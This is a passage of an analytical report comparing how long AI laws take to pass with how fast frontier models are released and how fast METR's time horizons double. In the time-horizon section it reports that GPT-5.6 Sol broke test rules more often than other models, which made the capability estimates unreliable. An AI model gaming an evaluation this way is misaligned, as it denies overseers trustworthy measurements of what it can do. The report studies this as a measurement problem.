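| Wiener introduces SB 53 (7 January 2025) | 265 | 359 |
| Wiener introduces SB 1047 (7 February 2024) | 600 | 694 |

Only the middle row, the formal introduction of SB 53, matches the definition of lead time used for the AI Act. But it is the least meaningful of the three dates, because nothing about frontier-model transparency happened that day.

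In some ways, the two bills can be treated as one effort of nearly two years, because they had the same sponsor and dealt with the same worry, and the veto of SB 1047 led directly to the report behind SB 53. But their contents differ a lot. SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to have a written safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly's analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower" and its approach very light-touch.

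Newsom chose to reject the first bill, SB 1047, so counting the following year as delay assumes that California should have had a law of this kind in 2024, which the bill's opponents would dispute. The 694 days are a good measure of how long supporters waited for a law on frontier models, but 83 days is closer to how quickly California can legislate once its leaders agree.

New York's law raises the same difficulty. S. 8828 repealed and replaced the article that the RAISE Act had created. The original, as reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The replacement has no such ban and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Digital Policy Alert dates the start of the amendment to 8 January 2026, so the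 text that will bind developers in 2027 will have taken 358 days, not 667.

The measured time depends slightly on which chamber's bill you count from. The Senate version of New York's RAISE Act was introduced on 27 March 2025, 22 days after the Assembly version, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). In Texas, the sponsor of HB 149 had filed a much broader bill, HB 1709, in December 2024, and counting from that bill adds 81 days.

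These choices can easily double or triple a state's lead time, though none of them is wrong. They affect the EU figures less because the Commission's April 2021 proposal was already recognisably the AI Act, except for the chapter on general-purpose models.

### Bills that never pass

A table of enacted laws leaves out most of the bills that legislators introduce. Early in the 2025 session, MultiState was tracking 781 AI-related bills in 47 states (*The RAISE Act*, 2025). State lawmakers had introduced nearly 700 in 2024 (Neuillé, *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, 2025). These totals overstate the problem because some bills are duplicates in the other chamber and many only touch on AI.

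Few broad state AI bills have become law. Eighteen states proposed broad AI regulations in 2024, but only three enacted bills, all of them narrower, according to the law firm Constangy (2025). Virginia looked likely to follow Colorado in 2025, until Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed HB 2094, arguing that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected consumers.

Colorado did pass a broad law, but many of its other bills fail. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, describes 15 technology bills from the 2026 session, not all of them about AI. Seven became law, seven died in the legislature and Governor Polis vetoed one. A staff summary tends to cover notable bills, so the share of all bills that passed could be quite different.

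Leaving out failures makes the wait for a law look shorter than it is. Suppose a legislator introduces the same bill every January, each attempt takes six months, and each has a one-in-four chance of becoming law. Anyone who times the bill that finally passes will get six months. On average, however, three attempts fail first, so the average wait from the first bill to the law is three and a half years. In general, if each yearly attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

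average wait in years = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* + the length of the successful attempt

With Constangy's figure of three states in 18, *p* would be one in six and the average wait would be five and a half years. That is almost certainly too pessimistic as a forecast, because the odds change. Constangy compares AI bills with state privacy laws, which two states enacted in 2021, two in 2022, seven in 2023 and eight in 2024. Legislators could copy a text that others had already debated, much as New York did with SB 53. But the three AI laws passed in 2024 were narrower than their sponsors had wanted, so the chance of passing a *broad* law that year was lower than one in six.

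The same bias affects comparisons between governments. When a bill fails in Colorado, the figures exclude it and count its successor from day 0. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act was pending for three years while Parliament and the Council argued, and the figures include all of that time. If EU proposals expired after 120 days, the laws that passed would seem very quick, even though Europeans might have waited just as long for them.

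Some failed bills were bad ideas and others duplicated existing rules, so not all of them should count as delayed laws. The wait matters if the state eventually wanted the law, which is clear only for bills that someone later revived.

### Federal provisions

Federal AI provisions have often taken longer than the state laws to go from proposal to enactment. Hung and colleagues report that several federal provisions took over a year, while the state laws took 13 to 289 days to be signed.

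The provisions are minor, and none of them regulates the companies that develop AI. The slowest, at 664 days, is the hydrology fellowship already mentioned. Another, at 445 days, sets up AI training for federal employees who handle government purchasing. A third, at 435 days, is a section of a law against human trafficking that deals with changes to systems and processes. Congress probably didn't spend 664 days debating a fellowship, since minor provisions often wait to be passed as part of a larger bill.

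Hung and colleagues give these as examples of slow enactment and do not report an average, so the figures don't establish how long a typical federal AI provision takes. Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not passed by the end of it die, as they do in the states. The measured wait for an enacted bill can therefore hardly exceed about 730 days, even if its supporters had been trying for longer. The 664-day wait is close to that limit.

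Their concern about the gap is still reasonable. They accept that sound law needs careful deliberation, but warn that a long gap can delay safeguards or lead to hurried action later. Colorado's experience suggests that legislators may also pass a law in a hurry and then spend the next two years deliberating over it.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer in scope to the EU's law than any of the state laws is. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI and generative AI, and includes measures to promote the industry. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect 392 days later, on 22 January 2026. The Assembly had merged 19 bills into one, so the law has no single date of proposal. But none of those bills could predate the Assembly's term, which began on 30 May 2024, so the law took at most 210 days from proposal to final vote and at most 602 days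 from proposal to taking effect.

That is about a quarter of the time the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will have taken. It also understates how long South Korea took, for the reason just described. Members of the previous Assembly had introduced AI bills from 2020 onwards, which lapsed when its term ended in May 2024. Counting from the first of those bills, the effort lasted more than five years. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so the law again applies well before it is enforced.

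China's rules on generative AI went from proposal to application faster than any of these laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft for comment on 11 April 2023. It adopted the final version in May, and the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August, as Neuillé recounts. They took effect 126 days after the draft came out and 258 days after ChatGPT launched.

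The measures are an administrative rule, which the regulator issued together with other government bodies, so no parliament had to vote on them. The regulator also had recent practice, having issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for synthetic media such as deepfakes, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. The right comparison for speed is with rules that a Western government can make on its own authority, such as Canada's directive on automated decisions or the Commission's delegated acts. Supporters of an EU or US statute have to win over people who are free to vote against it, and in California and New York this took up a large part of the lead time.

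## How often do developers release a new frontier model?

OpenAI took about 1,000 days to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 877 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 98 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. The choice of interval can therefore change the number of generations counted while a law is made by a factor of ten. In 2026 the typical interval was between about six weeks and just over a year, depending on how releases are counted.

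The table below lists the main models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Most of the dates come from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The list runs to mid-August 2026.

| Developer | Whole-number release | Later named releases before the next whole number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, June 2020 | GPT-3.5 (with ChatGPT), 30 November 2022 |
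| OpenAI | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November 2023; GPT-4o, 13 May 2024; o1-preview, 12 September 2024; o1, 17 December 2024; GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025; GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025; o3, 16 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GPT-5.1, 13 November 2025; GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025; GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026; GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026; GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026; GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 |
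| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude, 14 March 2023 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, 11 July 2023 | Claude 2.1, 21 November 2023 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025; Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025; Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025; Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026; Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026; Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 |
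| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Opus 5, 24 July 2026; Fable 5.1, by 9 September 2026; Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026; Opus 5.5, by 16 November 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro, 13 December 2023 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14 May 2024 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 February 2025; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 |
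| Google | Gemini 4, between mid-August and early December 2026 | None |

The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and the date for Fable 5.2 from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Even a release date involves some choice. Epoch dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, but Anthropic announced it on 4 March. Epoch dates a version of GPT-4 Turbo to 25 January 2024, though OpenAI had announced it in November 2023, so the table uses the announcement date.

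Some models reach different customers on different days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave the model to some organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A model can also go offline after its release. Harvey's *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, went offline, and was back by 2 July with new guardrails and limited access. These differences hardly matter when releases are a year apart, but they can matter when releases are four weeks apart.

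### Three counting rules

For each developer, the *whole-number rule* counts only the first model with a new whole number in its name. Most people probably mean this by a generation, and developers use the word this way too. Anthropic describes Fable 5 on its *Claude Fable* page as the start of the company's fifth model generation.

The *named-release rule* counts every entry in the table, again separately for each developer. The table leaves out most small, cheap versions, OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" versions, and updates that kept an old name.

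The *record rule* counts any release, regardless of name or developer, that set a new best score on a stated index of capability, here the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, and gives more weight to the benchmarks that best distinguish between models. Epoch AI explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and that a ten-point gain is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on it.

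Between March 2023 and mid-August 2026, 18 models held the record:

| Model | Release date | ECI score | Days since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (updated) | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 38 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 84 |
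| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 28 |
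| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 47 |

OpenAI set 13 of the 18 records, Anthropic three and Google two.

### Has the interval shortened?

The table below gives the median interval in days under each rule. An interval belongs to the period in which it ended, so the 877-day interval from GPT-4 to GPT-5 falls under 2024–2025.

| Rule | 2020–2023 | 2024–2025 | 2026 |
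|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, OpenAI | about 1,000 (one interval) | 877 (one interval) | 392 (one interval) |
| Whole numbers, Anthropic | 119 (one interval) | 341 | 383 (one interval) |
| Whole numbers, Google | – | 353 | 268 to 382 (one interval) |
| Whole numbers, all three developers' intervals together | too few | 364 | 383 |
| Named releases, OpenAI | 237 | 96 | 56 |
| Named releases, Anthropic | 126 | 87 | 45 (to July) |
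| Named releases, Google | – | 153 | at least 134 |
| ECI records, any developer | no data | 55 | 48 (to June) |

OpenAI and Anthropic put out named releases more often than they used to. OpenAI's median gap between releases fell from about eight months to about three, and then to eight weeks in 2026, counting GPT-6.2 as the next release after GPT-6.

Leaving out borderline models changes the medians but does not reverse the trend. OpenAI's median for 2024–2025 rises from 96 days to 113 without GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, which scored well below o1, a model already on sale. Anthropic's 2026 median rises from 45 days to 56 without Claude Opus 5, which scored slightly below the earlier Fable 5.

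Google's releases are harder to classify. Epoch lists no new full-size Gemini between February and mid-August 2026, but Google released three Flash models in that time. Flash is its smaller and cheaper line, yet Gemini 3.7 Flash outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro by two and a half points. If these Flash models count as frontier releases, Google's median time between releases in 2026 falls to between 63 and 89 days, depending on the release date of Gemini 4.

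Counting only whole-number generations gives a different result. OpenAI's now arrive much faster than they used to, but Anthropic's intervals lengthened from 119 days to 233 and then 448, before falling to 383. Google has started a new number roughly once a year since 2023. All three developers now take about a year, and the combined median has not shortened since 2024. There are too few intervals for the 19-day difference between 364 and 383 days to mean anything.

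The record rule shows little change since 2024. The median interval fell from 55 days to 48, but the second figure is based on four intervals. It also leaves out the interval after Fable 5, whose score no model had beaten by mid-August, 65 days later. Including that interval would raise the median only to 49 days.

There are no comparable records for most of 2020–2023. Epoch AI's current data begin in 2023, and GPT-4 led from March through the end of that year. Epoch extended an earlier version of the index back to December 2021 but warned that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

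The record rule also counts every improvement, however small. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points each, well within the uncertainty of the scores. If a model must beat the last counted record by at least two points, the median gap between records in 2024–2025 rises from 55 days to 113. Two such records followed in 2026, after 84 and 49 days, and then none until at least mid-August.

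Whether a model sets a record also depends on the index. Epoch AI's newsletter of 12 September 2026 reported that GPT-6 Astra had set records. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its own Intelligence Index, so Astra did not set a record by itself there.

Even on one index, a model's score can change after its release. Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points in an earlier Epoch analysis and has 153.1 in the September data, because Epoch fits all the scores together and new results can shift old ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch changed its method on 4 November 2026, so later scores should not be put in the same table as earlier ones.

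### What version numbers hide

OpenAI released seven other models in the table during the 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and six more in the 392 days between GPT-5 and GPT-6. Counting only whole-number versions gives two steps from GPT-4 to GPT-6, while counting every named model in the table gives 15.

Hung and colleagues used the 98 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 to illustrate the speed of AI development, but this interval is a poor measure of how quickly capability changes. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 on the ECI, slightly below GPT-5, although the difference is too small to mean much. It may have improved in ways the index does not capture, such as its manner in conversation. GPT-5.2 came only 28 days later and added 3.7 points.

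A new whole-number version can bring little progress. Claude Opus 4 began Claude's fourth generation but scored only 1.2 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older. The point releases from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.8 added another 14.7 points, and Fable 5, which began the fifth generation, added 4.8. Point releases therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the gain from Opus 4 to Fable 5.

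In October 2024 Anthropic released a second model called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large improvement that scored 4.3 points higher than the first. The whole-number rule and the named-release rule don't count it because the name didn't change. The record rule doesn't count it either, because OpenAI's o1-mini had already scored higher.

Point releases can also bring large improvements on particular tasks. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 more than doubled its predecessor's score on a version of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called a new generation of intelligence, scored six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, matching Fable 5.1.

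The newest model may make little difference for ordinary uses. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 was not much better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage was in long or difficult tasks. This is a reviewer's impression, but it suggests that such a release might require changes to a rule on autonomous hacking without affecting one on customer service chatbots.

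One model can also have several names. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Counting both would record two releases on a day when only one new model came out.

OpenAI's releases have become more frequent since 2024, but the best ECI score has not risen any faster. Epoch finds that it has risen at a roughly constant rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. This fits Segreto's account of smaller, more frequent releases.

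### Models that the public cannot use yet

These dates are when customers got each model. Developers have working models earlier because they need time to test them, and they use some of them in their own work. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 to help with software migrations during pre-release testing, though Anthropic didn't say in its announcement for how long.

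A restricted release gives another rough measure of the delay before a model reaches the public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 for selected organisations only. Fable 5, which its maker describes as a "Mythos-level" model, was released to the public 63 days later. The two were not necessarily the same model. Mythos Preview must also have existed inside the company before April, so 63 days probably underestimates the full delay.

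Outsiders otherwise have to guess. In *My picture of the present in AI*, an AI researcher expects the best internal models to handle longer tasks than the best public ones, but this is not a measurement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes its time horizons only once a model is public, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that it skips some releases.

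In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic said it wanted to narrow the gap between what frontier developers know and what the public knows. The three measures do not include the number of days between a model's first internal use and its release, which Anthropic could publish for past models without revealing how it built them.

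METR came closer to measuring the internal pace. It studied Anthropic's data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). The estimate has a wide range, roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

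Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public scores also suggest that progress sped up. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 ECI points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 22 points a year between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5. That is an acceleration of about 1.7 times, which is within METR's range. If Anthropic had been holding back its progress for longer and longer, the public scores should have risen more slowly than METR's estimate implies. They didn't clearly do so, but the estimate is too rough to rule out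 a growing delay.

If every model reaches the public four months after the developer starts using it, the intervals in this section stay the same, because every release date moves by the same amount. The intervals change only if the delay varies. For example, if a developer starts using one model in January and releases it in March, then starts using the next in July and releases it in November, the public releases are eight months apart, although the developer began using the models only six months apart.

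Developers have begun to publish internal records of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after its first stage of training. OpenAI released its record in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss could help outsiders follow progress without relying on product names. But it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants, so outsiders cannot tell from a loss curve when a finished model was ready to use.

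## How fast does measured capability double?

The length of software tasks that the best AI agents can complete has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time is a little over four months for models released since 2023, and about three months for those released since 2024. The latest estimate, from November 2026, is 3.6 months.

These figures all come from METR's work on time horizons. Time horizons are easier for people outside the field to understand than the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because they are measured in hours of skilled work rather than arbitrary points. However, METR's tasks cover a much narrower range of work.

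### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's researchers introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). They first timed people on tasks from two existing collections and on 66 new, shorter ones. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they take a skilled person anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours.

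METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

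An AI agent (a model with software that lets it use tools) then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. A program marks each attempt as a success or failure, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0%, to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a human expert needs, then

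ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

A more capable agent has a larger α, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is *t* = 2^(α/β).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and β is 0.6. The formula predicts that it will succeed on 91% of attempts at four-minute tasks, 80% at twelve-minute tasks and 14% at eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore twelve minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a gap of about that size in their data.

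Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for the models that set a record, and fits a straight line. A line that rises by 2.8 doublings a year, for example, means a doubling time of about 131 days. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

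### The estimates so far

METR has used three sets of tasks. The original set, TH1, had 170 tasks by the time METR replaced it in January 2026 with TH1.1, which has 228. TH2 followed in November 2026. The yearly growth in the last column is calculated from the doubling time.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6 times |
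| TH1 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6 times |
| TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9 times |
| TH1 | Since 2024 | 109 days | – | 10 times |
| TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | – | 17 times |
| TH1.1 and TH2 | To late 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | – | 10 times |

The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. METR did not test models from before 2023 on TH1.1, but using their TH1 results, the doubling time since 2019 is still 196 days. It is less than half that when measured from 2024.

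The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Between TH1 and TH1.1, the estimate for the period since 2023 fell by about a fifth, although the AI models had not changed. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. On the new set, the horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set better, but thinks its mix of difficulty is probably slightly different.

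Estimates for short periods are less stable because those periods contain few record-setting models. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). Both are longer than the 109 days that METR later calculated on TH1 for the whole period since 2024.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, but no starting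 year. That is about 110 days, which falls between the TH1.1 doubling times of 89 and 131 days, so it doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up or slowed down.

Some coverage of the November results understates the change since 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal both give four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart. Kwa and colleagues reported about seven months, although they noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

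Forecasts based on the older trend have been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, which is roughly the top of Cotra's range. The comparison is loose because the task set had changed in between.

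### When the tasks are too short

A test cannot accurately measure a model's 50% point if the model can do nearly every task on it. TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and had estimated the rest.

The uncertainty grew quickly as models approached this limit. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the estimate was 5.3 hours, with an interval of 2.8 to 12 hours. For Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, so METR could not tell from this one model whether progress was ahead of or behind the trend.

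In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on TH1.1. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, show how unreliable they can be. The model broke the rules of the test more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

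| Rule-breaking attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or over 16 months of progress at the November rate. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. That approach is reasonable for assessing one model's risks, but using the resulting judgment as evidence that the trend had continued would be circular.

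TH2 adds much longer tasks, which should help, but Faisal reports that most of its human completion times are also estimates. Timing a week-long task properly means paying several skilled people for a week each, and some will fail.

### How much errors in the human times matter

Errors in the human timings affect the doubling time less than they affect the individual horizons. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time doesn't change. On the logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up without getting steeper.

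*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis, which treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. The new version allows for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that nobody completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because METR's usual average includes only people who succeeded. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

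ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with the length of the task. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, its times for long tasks would be too short by the standard it uses for easy ones. It would then underestimate the capability of recent models more than that of old ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. Nobody can check this unless METR releases more data about who attempted which tasks.

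### Are all doublings the same size?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a curve that could rise steeply in some places and slowly in others, then checked how well each version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. Both of their versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

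The curve was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range that take a person longer are hardly any harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, their corrected estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

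This is less damaging to the trend than it may sound. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the logarithms of the horizons on METR's chart. A doubling on that chart may therefore be a fairly consistent step in ability, even where it isn't an accurate doubling of task length. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth.

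They are more doubtful about extending the method to longer tasks. The relationship between human time and difficulty is close to a straight line outside the flat region, but it may not stay that way for tasks lasting weeks or months. Horizons could jump with little improvement in the models if a month-long software project consists mostly of parts that AI can already do. Horizons could also stall while the models keep improving on everything else, if such a project depends on some skill that shorter tasks don't test.

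### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically. People's jobs often have none of these features. METR compares the times people take on its tasks to those of a new hire or freelancer, who would take longer than someone already familiar with the project.

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that agents did much worse on "messier" tasks. In later work, METR found similar exponential trends in other subjects, although the horizons varied widely. It also found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests graded it.

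The November 2026 evaluation included some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On test design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. There are only a few of these tasks, and nobody has derived a doubling time from them.

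Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks its staff actually do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

The largest gap is in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). OpenAI and Google had published data on how well AI does the work their own employees give it. Naam calculated the models' horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time, and compared it with the horizon that METR's chart implies for models with the same ECI scores. Faisal gives the real-work horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. The horizons implied by METR's chart were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, or roughly nine and six hours.

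METR did not measure those nine- and six-hour figures. Naam's comparison relies on converting one index into another, for models near or beyond the range TH1.1 could measure. Still, a conversion error would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 33. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

A gap like this affects the doubling time only if it changes. If the real-work horizon is always 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, both double at the same rate, and real work is about five doublings behind, or about a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. But Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continued, the doubling time for real work would be longer than any of METR's figures.

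Four months is too short to settle this, especially because the work probably changes along with the models. As employees learn what AI can do, they may replace easy requests with harder ones. Success rates at a given task length could then stay flat even though the models were getting more useful. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

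### Is the doubling time still getting shorter?

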